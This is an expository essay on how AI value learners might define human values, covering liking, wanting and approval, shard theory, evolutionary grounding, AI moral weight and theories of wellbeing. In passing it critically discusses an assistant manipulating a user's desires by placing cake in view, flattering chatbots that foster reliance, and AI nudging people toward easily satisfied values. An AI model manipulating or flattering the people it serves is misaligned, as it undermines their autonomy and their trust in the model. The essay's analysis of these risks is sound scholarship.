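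The proposal attributes liking to endorphins, which are opioids that the body produces itself, and wanting to dopamine. The dopamine claim is a reasonable simplification, although Berridge and colleagues report that dopamine also helps to produce dread. The endorphin claim is less accurate, because endocannabinoids, the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals, can also increase liking, and opioids often increase wanting alone. Korb and colleagues found that blocking opioids reduced people's effort about as much as blocking dopamine did. Soutschek, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, also found that blocking opioids affects brain connections related to wanting. But these mistakes don't matter much for the proposal, because the robot would measure expressions, choices and statements, not brain chemicals.

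More importantly, these measurements don't correspond neatly to liking, wanting and approval. The team assumed that wanting always comes before action, but habits can produce action without it. Carruthers describes rats that had developed a habit of pulling a chain for food and kept pulling it when they were full and no food came. Approval also affects choices. If the woman eats fruit on 27 evenings out of 100 because she remembers her diet, a reward function inferred from her choices already includes some of her disapproval of cake. Adding her stated disapproval would count that part twice.

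People's facial expressions may also fail to match their questionnaire answers about what they like. Berridge and colleagues cite evidence that liking reactions can occur without conscious pleasure, for example after someone sees a happy face too briefly to notice it. They suggest that immediate reactions may sometimes be more accurate than introspection. But if the woman's face shows pleasure she doesn't feel, it isn't obvious why an assistant should try to produce more of it.

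### Combining the scores

Suppose that the measurements work, and that the kitchen assistant has the following scores for the woman, on scales from −10 to 10.

| | Liking | Wanting | Approval | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 4 | 6 | −5 | 5 |
| Fruit | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |

Fruit wins by 9 to 5. But if we double the wanting scores, to 12 for cake and 2 for fruit, cake wins by 11 to 10. The doubling could happen without any change in the woman, simply because the designer assumed a β of 0.5 instead of 1 when inferring wanting from her choices. In this example, multiplying the wanting scores by anything above 1.8 puts cake ahead.

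The team recognised that the scores would need a common scale, but there are many ways to create one. Suppose the assistant rescales each measure so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1. Cake then beats fruit by 2 to 1 because it is ahead on liking and wanting. But if someone adds stale biscuits to the menu, with scores of −6 for liking, −4 for wanting and −5 for approval, the same method puts fruit ahead of cake by 2.4 to 2, even though the woman would never choose the biscuits.

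Other ways of combining the scores avoid some of these problems. The assistant could use approval as a veto, ruling out any option with a negative approval score, or choose the option whose lowest score is highest. The table shows how these rules are affected by doubling the wanting scores, and by asking the woman to rate her approval from 0 to 20 instead of −10 to 10, which adds 10 to both approval scores.

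| Rule | Original scores | Wanting doubled | Approval from 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | Fruit, 9 to 5 | Cake, 11 to 10 | Fruit, 19 to 15 |
| Veto if approval is below 0 | Fruit | Fruit | No veto, so undecided |
| Highest minimum | Fruit, 1 to −5 | Fruit, 2 to −5 | Cake, 4 to 1 |

Summing depends on the size of each unit but not on where zero is. The veto depends on where zero is, and taking the minimum can depend on both. A designer could easily move the veto to 10 on the new scale, but he would have to know that 10 is the number that separates her approval from her disapproval.

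The veto also treats mild and strong disapproval alike. If the woman slightly disapproved of a dessert she loved and badly wanted, the assistant would never serve it, and if she disapproved of eating any dessert, the assistant would have nothing to offer. Taking the minimum score protects her from an option that is very bad in one respect, but favours options that are mediocre in every respect. If a plain cracker scored 2 on each measure, the assistant would choose it over fruit under the original scores, because fruit's lowest score is 1.

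The 2018 team thought the best rule would vary from case to case, and suggested asking people how to combine their own preferences. This lets the woman compare actual evenings instead of numbers on unrelated scales. She might say she wants to follow her diet on weekdays but eat whatever she likes on her birthday, which none of the rules in the table can represent.

However, her answer is a statement about what she approves of, so approval would determine how much approval counts. She might also answer differently in the evening. Armstrong has a more systematic version of this idea, according to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*. He would sort preferences by level, with preferences about preferences higher up, and combine them from the top down, updating the procedure after each level. This gives the learner an order to work in, but it relies heavily on the top-level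 preferences being sound.

### Which one has authority?

Liking seems to matter. If two desserts are otherwise the same, the woman has a reason to choose the one she will enjoy more. Some philosophers hold that pleasure is all that makes a life go well. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* also draws on research about emotion, but uses it to define values themselves. Still, pleasure can be misleading. A drug may feel wonderful while it ruins someone's health, and a person can enjoy praise that she hasn't earned. An assistant that maximised liking as measured by facial expressions would have the same flaw as the happy-face system that Soares discussed.

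Following wanting lets people act on their own motives, and the salt-deprived rats suggest that wanting can respond to needs that past experience doesn't reveal. But wanting can also be compulsive, as in addiction, or depend on nearby cues. This dependence on cues makes wanting a risky target for an assistant that arranges the kitchen, because the assistant could make the woman want cake by leaving it on the counter and then treat her wanting as a reason to serve it.

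Approval seems to have the strongest claim because it is the person's own judgement of her desires. She can judge that a pleasure is harmful or that an urge is compulsive, while the pleasure and the urge themselves include no such judgement. But approval can be internalised pressure. If the woman's family mocked her weight for years, she may disapprove of cake because she has absorbed their contempt rather than because she has thought about her health. Some people sincerely believe that they don't deserve to be happy. A learner that always followed approval would help to enforce these judgements.

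None of the three should therefore always take priority, and how much weight each deserves depends partly on how it arose. A value learner could reasonably discount an addict's craving if he no longer enjoys the drug and wishes he could stop, because liking and approval both count against the craving and science can explain why it persists. The woman's case is harder because she does like cake slightly more than fruit. Her wanting isn't simply a malfunction, but it is much stronger than the difference in pleasure would suggest.

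### Using the disagreement

An assistant that kept the three scores separate could notice this pattern. It might tell the woman that she seems to enjoy fruit almost as much as cake, and ask whether it should keep the cake out of sight. She could agree, say that she values the occasional indulgence, or say that the assistant has misread her face. An assistant that had only a combined score of 5 for cake would have no reason to ask.

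The assistant shouldn't ask every evening, and it should be careful about when it asks. Berridge and colleagues note that vividly imagining a reward may be enough to trigger wanting in people, so asking her about cake after dinner could make her want it. Asking in the morning would avoid this but might bias her answer towards fruit. Asking at both times would at least show whether her answer depends on the time of day.

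The 2018 team also argued that using several measures makes it harder for a system to do well by exploiting the flaws in one of them. This is true if the measures have different flaws, but a flattering chatbot, like those Cheng and colleagues tested, may do well on all of them. Someone who relies on such a chatbot may enjoy talking to it, choose it every day and approve of doing so. An assistant that asked questions only when the measures disagreed would then never ask about this reliance.

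## Can values be defined by how the brain learns or how it evolved?

What the woman likes, wants and approves of doesn't explain how she came to care about cake or her diet. Some researchers try to define values by that history, either by how a brain learns from reward or by how evolution shaped the brain. Their proposals could give a value learner evidence that it can't get from her choices.

### Reward and value

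Reinforcement learning distinguishes reward from value. Reward is a signal that the learner receives at a particular moment. The value of a situation is the total reward the learner can expect from then on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

value = expected reward now + γ × expected reward one step later + γ² × expected reward two steps later + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose eating cake gives the woman a reward of 4 and γ is 0.9. Standing in the bakery, one step before she eats, brings no reward but has a value of 3.6. Turning into the bakery's street, two steps before, has a value of 3.24. If the baker switches to a recipe she dislikes, the reward falls at her first bite, but the value she gives to the street falls only after some disappointing visits.

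In theories of the brain, a reward function is the rule by which the brain produces its own teaching signal, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning it is an observer's description of a person. A teaching signal can be useful without measuring what is good for the person.

To explain where this rule comes from, Sotala turns to work by Singh and co-authors on evolved reward functions. Evolution favours animals with high fitness, which depends on how many descendants they and their relatives leave. An animal can't observe how its actions affect its fitness, so it can't learn to maximise fitness directly. It can only learn from rewards for things it can detect, such as food or pain. Singh and co-authors therefore define the optimal reward function by its results:

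optimal reward function = the r for which the average of F(h) is highest

The agent tries to maximise r. Its life history, h, depends on what it learns and on which of many possible environments it lives in, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. The agent never observes F.

In one of their simulations, agents could act during the first half of their lives, but nothing they did could increase their fitness until the second half. The best reward function rewarded young agents for learning simple skills that they would need later. Sotala suggests that this explains why people enjoy play and exploration for their own sake. The simulation makes the explanation plausible, but it can't show that human playfulness evolved this way.

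### Sotala's definition

Sotala argues that the concept of preference is too limited to define human values, because it covers only which option a person picks and not what happens inside her. In a test called "Less Is More", children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats, although they understand that they will get the tray with two. An observer who inferred their preferences from their choices alone would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

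A preference recorded without its reasons also gives no guidance when the world changes. American law once held that a landowner controlled everything above his land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the decision seemed right because landowners lost little and everyone gained a new way to travel. A system that had recorded only the old preference could not have worked this out.

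He proposes that human values are concepts abstracted from situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the person comes to value these concepts for their own sake. The brain marks the concepts with affect, a pleasant or unpleasant feeling that varies with context. This affect would then encode at least part of the brain's value function.

The proposal assumes that brains group situations by the rewards they lead to. As support, Sotala cites a DeepMind system that learned to play 49 Atari games. In *Space Invaders*, the system's internal representations were similar for some screens that looked different but had similar expected rewards, and less similar for some that looked alike but had different expected rewards. By analogy, the woman's concept of a treat might include both a birthday party and her grandmother's kitchen, even if they look nothing alike to her.

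Affect has some of the properties a value function needs. It changes with the state of the body, as when the rats came to like strong salt when they were short of it. It also spreads from an outcome to the steps that lead to it. Someone who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any occasion when a friend might suggest one. A reinforcement learner similarly passes value back from the cake to the bakery to the street.

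The evidence that affect guides decisions is less direct. In one study, high-school students' feelings about images they associated with health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. In another, Americans' feelings about nuclear power predicted their support for it independently of their general worldview. These results fit the theory, but people may also come to feel good about things they already do or support.

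Emotions give the brain another way to group situations. According to appraisal theories, emotions result from evaluating what is happening. A person feels sad when she judges that she has permanently lost something valuable, such as a parent or a first love, even though the two losses may have no physical features in common. Sotala suggests that evolution made emotions that signal good situations rewarding and emotions that signal bad ones punishing. Marinier and Laird tested a simple version of this idea in a toy environment. Their agent with appraisals learned faster than a standard agent because it received frequent feedback on its progress, while the standard agent received feedback only when it reached its goal.

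Sotala extends the account to morality using Jonathan Haidt's theory that most moral judgements start as quick intuitions. Culture shapes these intuitions. In Orissa, India, for example, temples have zones of increasing purity, and only the priest may enter the innermost one. Children who grow up following such rules may later find ideas about sacredness self-evident.

People can want things without liking them, so affect may contain only part of the value function. Sotala still focuses on liking, because wanting something without liking it seems closer to a compulsion than to a value. He calls this a preliminary conjecture, but it is also a normative assumption, and the rest of his theory gives it little support. In reinforcement learning, a value function guides action, so it is more like wanting, while the pleasure of eating is more like the reward.

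### What an assistant would do with the definition

A value learner built on Sotala's definition would first identify what rewards a person, then map the person's concepts and the affect each one carries, and finally use the map to rank outcomes. The woman's map might attach positive affect to cake, fruit and being healthy, and negative affect to being someone who can't keep to a diet. The assistant would learn more from this map than from a record of 73 evenings, but it would still have to decide how far one slice of cake counts as failing to keep to a diet.

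If the map gives no clear answer about a scenario, Sotala suggests predicting how much reward the person would receive from living in it, and so how much she would come to value it. On its own, this would favour drugging her or rewriting her brain to be easily pleased. He therefore has the learner apply the same test to its own actions and ask whether she would approve of the rewriting, given her present values. If she wouldn't, the learner must not do it.

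When a person's values conflict, the learner would model how she might look at the question from different sides until one of them feels right. Sotala accepts that the result could depend on the order in which she considers her dilemmas, because intuitions she overrides in one may be weaker in the next. He sees this as useful flexibility. If a person could settle on any of several sets of values, the learner might nudge her towards the set that is easiest to satisfy, provided her current values allow it. He even imagines AI systems directing the world's population towards values that as many people as possible could share.

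Using the flexibility this way is risky because the values that are easiest to satisfy may be those of someone who has learned to expect little, which was Sen's worry about adaptive preferences. Asking for her permission helps, but a person who tends to please others might give it too readily.

Sotala lists several weaknesses in his theory. It isn't specific enough to make new predictions, and the brain may have several reward-learning systems instead of one. The theory also doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, as the woman seems to do when she eats cake and regrets it.

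Sotala still prefers his approach to an earlier proposal by Eren Sezener, which equates a person's values with the rewards in the simplest program that would generate their actions. Sotala doubted that simplicity would narrow the search enough, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports that doubt.

### Shard theory

In 2022, Quintin Pope, a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), proposed shard theory, which is also based on reward. In this theory, a value is a shard, meaning a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, describes how a shard could form. When a person sees a friend smile, her brain registers a reward and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or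 tell a joke. She is then more likely to have those thoughts again in similar situations.

Shards can support increasingly complex plans. *Shard Theory*, a comparison of the theory with psychology and neuroscience, recounts Pope and Turner's example of a baby who enjoys juice. The baby learns to grab the pouch, then to move around to look for it, and eventually to keep track of where it might be. Pope and Turner liken the way shards combine to bidding, with each active shard pushing for or against a plan. They don't think of shards as small agents with their own picture of the world, and they say most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a thermostat is.

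In both theories, rewards shape a person's values without being what she values. Values in Sotala's theory carry pleasant or unpleasant feelings, while shards only have to influence decisions. An addict's craving would therefore count as a shard, just as a friendship does.

We can apply the theory to the woman's dessert. Suppose that her cake shard favours cake by 1, and that her health shard, when fully active, favours fruit by 10. If the health shard is active to a degree w between 0 and 1, then:

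cake's lead = 1 − 10w

If the health shard is inactive at dinner (w = 0), cake leads by 1, and under the choice rule with β = 1 she eats it on 73 evenings out of 100. If the shard is slightly active in the morning (w = 0.2), cake trails by 1 and she orders it on 27 mornings out of 100. The model reproduces both records, and neither has to be explained as a mistake. It also suggests how an assistant could change her choice, since a running shoe by the table might activate the health shard and a cake on the counter might activate the other shard. But the model has no rule for which of the two the assistant should put there.

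*Shard Theory* finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles known types of learning, such as conditioning. It also argues that the theory neglects top-down influences, which may make learning less dependent on context. For example, the woman might read about diabetes and change her attitude to dozens of foods at once, without tasting any of them.

### Innate drives and valence

Pope and Turner assume that the brain learns most of its circuits from scratch, starting with crude reward circuitry that the genes specify. Turner's *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) argues for this. It is hard to find the concept "tree" inside a trained neural network, because nobody can predict where it will form. Similarly, the genome can't contain instructions to connect the neurons that represent death to the brain's fear circuits, because the neurons that represent death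 will probably not be in a predictable place. Turner infers that there are many values that genes can't specify directly.

The neuroscience behind shard theory owes much to Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. He explained his own view in the discussion of *The heritability of human values* (2022), an essay by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller that criticises shard theory. Byrnes says he likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and thousands of other things, and he obviously doesn't have a separate gene for each. Genes that affect taste or his sense of beauty contribute to these preferences, and so does experience. If he had had his first kiss by the river, he would probably like the river a bit more.

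Byrnes therefore distinguishes innate drives, which make up the brain's reward function, from learned desires, and complains that Pope and Turner use "values" to mean only the learned desires. He also doubts that the innate drives are crude. He guesses that describing the innate reward function would take thousands of lines of code, and describing everything an adult desires would take millions or billions. The reward function also changes as people mature, for example when puberty increases the sex drive.

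| Theory | What is innate | What people learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sotala | Basic sources of reward, such as food, the absence of pain and some emotional reactions | Concepts and the affect they carry |
| Shard theory | Fairly simple reward circuitry | Nearly all values, as influences that depend on context |
| Byrnes | An intricate reward function that changes with age, and the brain's large-scale wiring | Desires for particular things |

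Byrnes links drives to desires through valence, a signal that marks whatever a person is currently thinking as good or bad. She tends to pursue thoughts with positive valence and drop the others. Innate drives train the signal, and through experience it attaches to particular plans and ideas. Valence in this sense is closer to "this seems like a good idea" than to pleasure. If the thought of cake has positive valence after dinner, she will tend to act on it, even if she doesn't expect to enjoy the cake much.

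Gordon Worley, another writer on AI alignment, has proposed grounding values in valence. The idea is appealing because very different values, such as loyalty and comfort, might share one underlying quantity that a system could in principle measure. The proposal is more about what values consist of than where they come from, so it is compatible with different views about what is innate. But valence measured at dinner may conflict with valence measured at breakfast, and to add them up, the designer would have to decide how long each should count.

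### What heritability shows

Miller rejects Turner's argument about the genome. Genes build slightly different versions of a trait, and the versions that work best become more common, so genes don't have to locate a finished trait to produce it. If the need to locate things in a mature brain prevented genes from shaping values, he argues, it would also prevent them from shaping a spine or a retina. He describes the jumping spider's extra backward-facing eyes, which detect predators, as a fear of death built into the body.

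Turner replied that he doesn't doubt that evolution made people avoid dying. His claim is about how an individual brain develops. He says it can't include an innate circuit that fires only when someone thinks about death. The spider supports Turner's argument more than Miller's, because it avoids death by detecting predators and needs no concept of death. But Miller is right that the line between innate and learned is blurred. For example, lungs grow properly only if the air contains certain gases, yet few people would say that lungs learn their structure from the air.

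Miller's main evidence is heritability, the share of the differences between people that genetic differences account for:

heritability = variance due to genetic differences / total variance

Miller takes findings on heritability as evidence against shard theory, which he interprets as holding that genes set up the reward system before birth and that upbringing determines the rest. He cites a 2015 analysis of 2,748 papers on twins, covering 17,804 traits, which found an average heritability of 49%. Growing up in the same family typically had a negligible effect. Personality traits, which he treats as partly differences in what people find rewarding, are about 40% heritable, and political, religious and moral attitudes are moderately heritable too. Heritability often rises with age, and for intelligence it goes from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

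A preference can be highly heritable and still be learned. Suppose the variance in how much people like sweet food is 8, with 4 from genetic differences and 4 from differences in upbringing. Heritability is then 4/8, or 50%. If every family raised its children the same way, the variance from upbringing would fall to zero and heritability would rise to 100%, even though children would still learn from their upbringing. Similarly, a twin study within one country can reveal little about the effects of anything everyone there shares, such as cheap sugar.

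High heritability is therefore compatible with learned values. In reply, Pope guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values, and said that shard theory is about how they do so. Byrnes argued that people with similar innate reward functions will gradually end up living similar lives. A child whose drives would make authoritarian ideas appealing can't adopt them until she comes across them, so genetic differences in political views should become more visible with age.

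These replies support a version of shard theory in which people differ in their innate drives, but not the simple version, in which everyone starts with the same few drives and family upbringing accounts for the differences. Evidence about culture counts equally against the opposite view, that genes specify values in detail. The children in Orissa learned rules about purity that children elsewhere don't, which can be explained without supposing that their genes specified those rules.

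Miller expects AI systems to use genetic data. A system could start with the values of someone's relatives, or with a prediction from her genome, and adjust as it learned about her. He asks what the system should do when the prediction and her stated values disagree. Education might have helped her overcome her inherited tendencies, or advertising and propaganda might have alienated her from them. If the woman's genome predicted a strong taste for sweet things, her morning requests for fruit would be consistent with either explanation.

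### Defining values by evolution

Roger Dearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* defines human values as the evolved adaptations that give people preferences about outcomes. These values include liking flowers, parks and mild weather, as well as wanting things for oneself, such as all the money in the town's bank vaults. They also include the compromises that let people live together, such as accepting that most of that money belongs to others. Dearnaley presents this definition as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, which he considers too vague to give an AI system a target.

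He proposes giving advanced AI systems a definition of what to look for and having them do the research. He doesn't claim that evolutionary psychology already describes these values well. Learning still matters, because evolution can supply a readiness to learn. In his example, people aren't born afraid of snakes, but they recognise snakes as a category and quickly learn from others which ones to fear.

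On his account, evolved moral intuitions give only a partial ordering of outcomes, meaning that some pairs are left unranked. A utility function, which gives each outcome a number, is compatible with this ordering if it never reverses a pair that the ordering ranks. Suppose the kitchen assistant can serve cake, fruit, nothing or poison. Moral intuitions put poison last, which leaves 6 of the 24 possible rankings without ties. Cake is ahead of fruit in 3 of those 6.

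The partial ordering is useful for excluding disasters. Dearnaley's main example is killing all humans, which nearly everyone's intuitions rule out. He accepts that the ordering leaves many choices open, and that different societies can reasonably balance individual freedom and group cohesion differently. But a learner has to choose which dessert to serve, and the definition doesn't specify who decides among the compatible rankings.

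Dearnaley also wants the definition to supply a theory of human error. Evolutionary psychologists call it a "mismatch" when a trait that helped our ancestors does harm in a new environment. A taste for sugar and fat was useful to hunter-gatherers, but can now lead to diabetes and heart attacks. Such a theory could provide the normative assumption that can't be inferred from the woman's behaviour. If someone on the savannah had only an even chance of living long enough to suffer the later harm from a rich meal, it would have been correct to give that harm half its weight. The woman will almost certainly live to suffer it, so the same discount is now a mistake. Correcting it turns cake's lead of 1 into a deficit of 2.

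However, this calculation assumes that her impatience evolved as a response to early death, and the 73 evenings would look the same if she had learned it from a family that never saved anything. Dearnaley concedes that evolutionary hypotheses are easier to propose than to test, and that much of the field consists of plausible stories. He says the hypotheses can still be tested, for instance through psychological experiments, genetics or, eventually, large simulations. Miller points to thousands of papers that successfully analyse animal behaviour by its function. But biologists can often study the environment in which an animal's behaviour evolved, while nobody can observe how our ancestors lived. Until a hypothesis about a particular bias has passed some test, a learner shouldn't overrule anyone because of it.

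Dearnaley doesn't think evolutionary psychology can determine what to do about a mismatch. He imagines AI systems asking whether to respect the tastes people have, act on those they would have if they had fully adapted to modern life, find a compromise, or develop better appetite-reducing drugs. He observes that societies usually leave people alone when little is at stake and use warnings and social pressure when the stakes are higher. If there is no easy fix, he would have the AI discuss with people what their extrapolated selves would want. These selves would be like those in Yudkowsky's proposal, but also "more evolved", up to a point. The assistant would therefore probably let the woman have her slice, and say something if she developed early signs of diabetes.

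A commenter noted that this makes the proposal a continuation of coherent extrapolated volition, and Dearnaley agreed that calling it an alternative was an oversimplification. Another argued that human values conflict too much to serve as a target, and that because people evolved to favour their own tribe, a system that learned values from evolution would be pushed towards tribalism. Dearnaley answered that in a connected world with nuclear weapons it makes sense to treat the whole species as the tribe, and that the tendency to think in small groups is now maladaptive. The critic replied that technologically advanced tribes are destroying each other now. Dearnaley's answer may be good advice, but it corrects an evolved value by appealing to the consequences of keeping it. Someone who cared only about her own group could accept everything he says about how tribalism evolved and still disagree.

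### Moral weight for AI systems

The most controversial part of Dearnaley's proposal concerns whether AI systems should have moral weight, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. He argues that people evolved to treat others fairly because other people have survival drives that nobody can redesign, so cooperation was the best strategy. In his view, an AI system is a tool, and if alignment is possible, people can build it to care only about human wellbeing. He therefore considers it a category error to apply evolved rules of fairness to AI, and a dangerous one if it led people to give power to a system that was not fully aligned.

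Dearnaley would give moral weight to an uploaded human mind, because its motives evolved, and to AI systems that had evolved in the physical world. The argument doesn't depend on whether an AI system is made of silicon or is conscious. He thinks an aligned system would refuse moral weight if offered it. He compares such a system to the cow in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that wants to be eaten, and admits that many people will find this uncomfortable.

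One critic replied that the suffering of a sentient being matters to him regardless of what evolution has to do with it. This is a strong objection. Even if concern for others spread because cooperation was advantageous, people may feel it for beings that suffer, and not only for partners who can return a favour. The critic also denied that people must choose between giving AI systems moral weight and avoiding extinction. He argued that people can care about a dangerous human without letting him harm them, and that a society could store an AI system's weights until it knew how to treat the system well. Dearnaley did not object to storage if it was secure.

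Dearnaley also worries that AI systems could copy themselves and outvote everyone else. The critic pointed out that uploaded humans could do the same, so the problem comes from copying, not from confusing built minds with evolved ones. Dearnaley agreed that copies of an upload might have to share one person's moral weight.

In the discussion, he narrowed his conclusion, saying he did not believe that people should simply refuse AI systems moral weight. He is neutral about systems with low capabilities. He cautiously supports moral weight for poorly aligned systems that behave like humans and have around human ability, if nobody can build safer ones instead. He maintains that nobody should build an unaligned system more capable than humans, and that an aligned one would not want moral weight. This position is more moderate than his original argument, but it rests on the practical benefits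 of cooperating, so a weak system that suffered and could do nothing about it would still have no clear claim to moral weight.

### What caused a value and what it is about

Evolution favours whatever increases fitness, but people often don't care about fitness. A couple who use contraception because they don't want children are still pursuing what they value. None of these theories equates values with fitness. On Sotala's account, evolution selected rewards that tended to increase fitness in the past, and people then learned to value other things. Dearnaley identifies values with the adaptations themselves, not with the reproductive success that produced them.

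But Dearnaley's theory of error still depends on fitness, because a maladaptive trait is one that reduces fitness. By that standard, the couple's use of contraception is a clearer mistake than the woman's eating cake, which may not harm her until she is past childbearing age. Dearnaley avoids this conclusion by relying on reflection. He says that people who love sugar and fat also don't want to die, and that most welcome some help. This is a sensible reason to treat overeating as an error, but it depends on what people care about and would hold wherever their tastes came from.

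The cause of a value can also differ from its content. Genes that made parents love their children may have spread because those children carried the same genes. But a mother values the child himself, and might love him no less if she learned that the hospital had switched him at birth. Theories of learning face the same issue. The friend's smile in CHAI's example may have trained a person to seek out her friend, but she would not accept a mask with the same smile as a replacement.

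Sotala and the shard theorists have a good reply. On their theories, reward is only the cause, and the person comes to value the friend. Sotala also distinguishes values that survive when the original reward disappears from instrumental values, which don't. The reply works as long as the learner acts on the concept, but not if it falls back on predicting how much reward the person would receive, as Sotala suggests for uncertain cases, because the mask might do well on that measure.

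Suppose the woman's grandmother baked a cake every Sunday, and cake has comforted her ever since. She might then value sweetness, company, the memory of her grandmother and cake itself, among other things. An assistant could test which of these matter to her by suggesting that she invite a friend over, or by finding her grandmother's recipe for baked apples. If she then lost interest in the bakery's cake, the assistant would have learned something it had not learned from her choices on 73 evenings. But her disapproval of cake also has a history, perhaps her family's remarks about her weight. Both feelings came from rewards and punishments in the same childhood, so a theory of how people acquire values gives her no reason to trust one more than the other.

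## Should the target be wellbeing instead of preference?

The history of the woman's feelings about cake doesn't show which of them to trust, so an assistant might ignore them and serve whichever dessert is better for her. Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, and it can differ from what she chooses, says she wants or enjoys. Aiming at it could avoid some of Gabriel's objections to preferences. A man's wish to end his neighbours' sex life wouldn't matter unless it affected how well his own life went. A woman who has reconciled herself to poverty would still count as badly off if health and security are part of wellbeing. But these advantages depend on what wellbeing consists of, and philosophers disagree about that.

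### Theories and measures

A theory of wellbeing is an account of what makes a life good for someone, while a psychological model describes what tends to produce wellbeing or provides a way to measure it. A designer who confuses the two may optimise the wrong thing. For example, exercise improves many people's mood, but someone who thinks only pleasure matters has no reason to want people to exercise if it doesn't make them feel better.

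Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, sort the theories into four families:

- Hedonic theories equate wellbeing with pleasure and the absence of suffering.
- Desire theories equate it with getting what one wants, which may include the desires one wishes one had.
- Objective list theories hold that some things, such as friendship, autonomy and understanding, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them.
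- Perfectionist theories equate it with exercising human capacities well, including virtues such as courage and self-mastery.

Life satisfaction is sometimes grouped with hedonic measures of wellbeing, but it fits awkwardly there because it is a judgement about one's life as a whole. Someone can be satisfied with a hard life that contains little pleasure. Researchers usually measure life satisfaction with a survey question. Some measure feelings more directly, for instance with the U-index, which *Preferences as fairness judgments* describes as the proportion of time a person spends in an unpleasant state.

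Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, is a model of what produces wellbeing. According to the theory, people do well when they feel that their actions are their own (autonomy), that they are good at what they do (competence) and that they are close to others (relatedness).

Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, measures flourishing, a broad form of wellbeing, in six domains: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character, close relationships, and financial security. He chose the first five because nearly everyone wants them and because people value them for their own sake. He included financial security because it helps sustain the others. His measure is therefore close to an objective list, although he chose the items on it based on what people want.

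These accounts differ on the woman's dessert.

| Account | What matters about the dessert | Which is better for her |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | How good the cake feels, and how bad its later effects feel | Fruit if the later harm is 6, cake if it is 3 |
| Satisfied desire | What she wants, perhaps after reflection | Depends on whether her morning or evening desire counts |
| Objective goods | Health, but also friendship and control over her life | Usually fruit, but perhaps cake at a friend's birthday |
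| Perfection | Whether she exercises self-mastery | Fruit, if she turns the cake down herself |
| Life satisfaction | Whether desserts change how she judges her life | Hardly any difference |
| Self-determination theory | Whether she chooses freely, feels capable and has company | Depends more on how she chooses than on what she eats |
| VanderWeele's domains | Mainly happiness, health, character and relationships | Fruit for health and character, possibly cake for happiness |

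On a hedonic theory, harm counts only if she feels it. If half of the 6 units of later harm are damage to her arteries that she never notices, cake is better by 1 (4 − 3). Someone who values health for its own sake would still count all 6. VanderWeele's definition of character includes the ability to give up some happiness now for greater happiness later, so it favours fruit whenever the later harm is greater than the pleasure.

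An assistant that hid the cake might improve her health without improving her character or giving her a sense of autonomy. Measuring her wellbeing more precisely can't determine whether she is better off overall, because theories of wellbeing disagree about what to measure, and choosing one of them is another normative assumption.

### Do people choose what they expect to make them happier?

If people always chose what would make them happiest, a learner could use choices and measures of happiness interchangeably. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested whether people would choose the options they expected to make them happier. They surveyed 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. The surveys described pairs of options, such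 as an $80,000 job that allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a $140,000 job that allows 6. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average, but agreement varied greatly between choices. The table gives results for the Cornell students, leaving out those who expected to be equally happy either way.

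| Choice | Answers agreed | More common disagreement | Opposite disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| More sleep or more income | 75% | 23% chose income but expected to be happier with sleep | 1% |
| A highly selective college or a more sociable one | 75% | 22% chose the selective one but expected to be happier at the other | 3% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 62% | 35% chose the practical career but expected to be happier following their passion | 3% |

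In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured money more in their choices than in their predictions of happiness. If the disagreements between choice and prediction were only random errors, they should go in both directions about equally often, as they did for fruit.

Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each option would affect 11 other aspects of life. Expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in choices, the 11 other aspects alone explained 21%, and all 12 together explained 41%. Sense of purpose had the largest effect after happiness, followed by control over one's life, family happiness and social status. The other aspects mattered most in the choice between passion and career, where adding them raised the explained variation from 24% to 37%.

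Some psychologists interpret such disagreements as mistakes, but only 7% of the students said that theirs were mistakes, and 23% thought they would regret them. In case the disagreements came from weak self-control, the researchers also asked people which option they would want themselves to choose. The other aspects still helped to explain people's answers to this question.

The study's choices were hypothetical, so nobody had to live on the lower salary. Asking the same people both questions may also have exaggerated the disagreements between choice and expected happiness. When different people answered each question, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. However, the headline figure of 83% may make happiness look more decisive than it is, because each scenario tests only one trade-off.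 When some of the Denver patients compared leaving a legacy with three different levels of income, 22% of those with consistent answers chose against their expected happiness at least once, compared with an average of 12% at any one level.

The study covers people's expectations, which may be wrong. *Ecological Engineering* argues that people are poor at predicting their own happiness because they underestimate how quickly they get used to changes, and that they overestimate how much a higher income will help. A person could therefore lose happiness in two ways. She might choose the better-paid job even though she expects it to make her less happy, and it might then make her even less happy than she expected.

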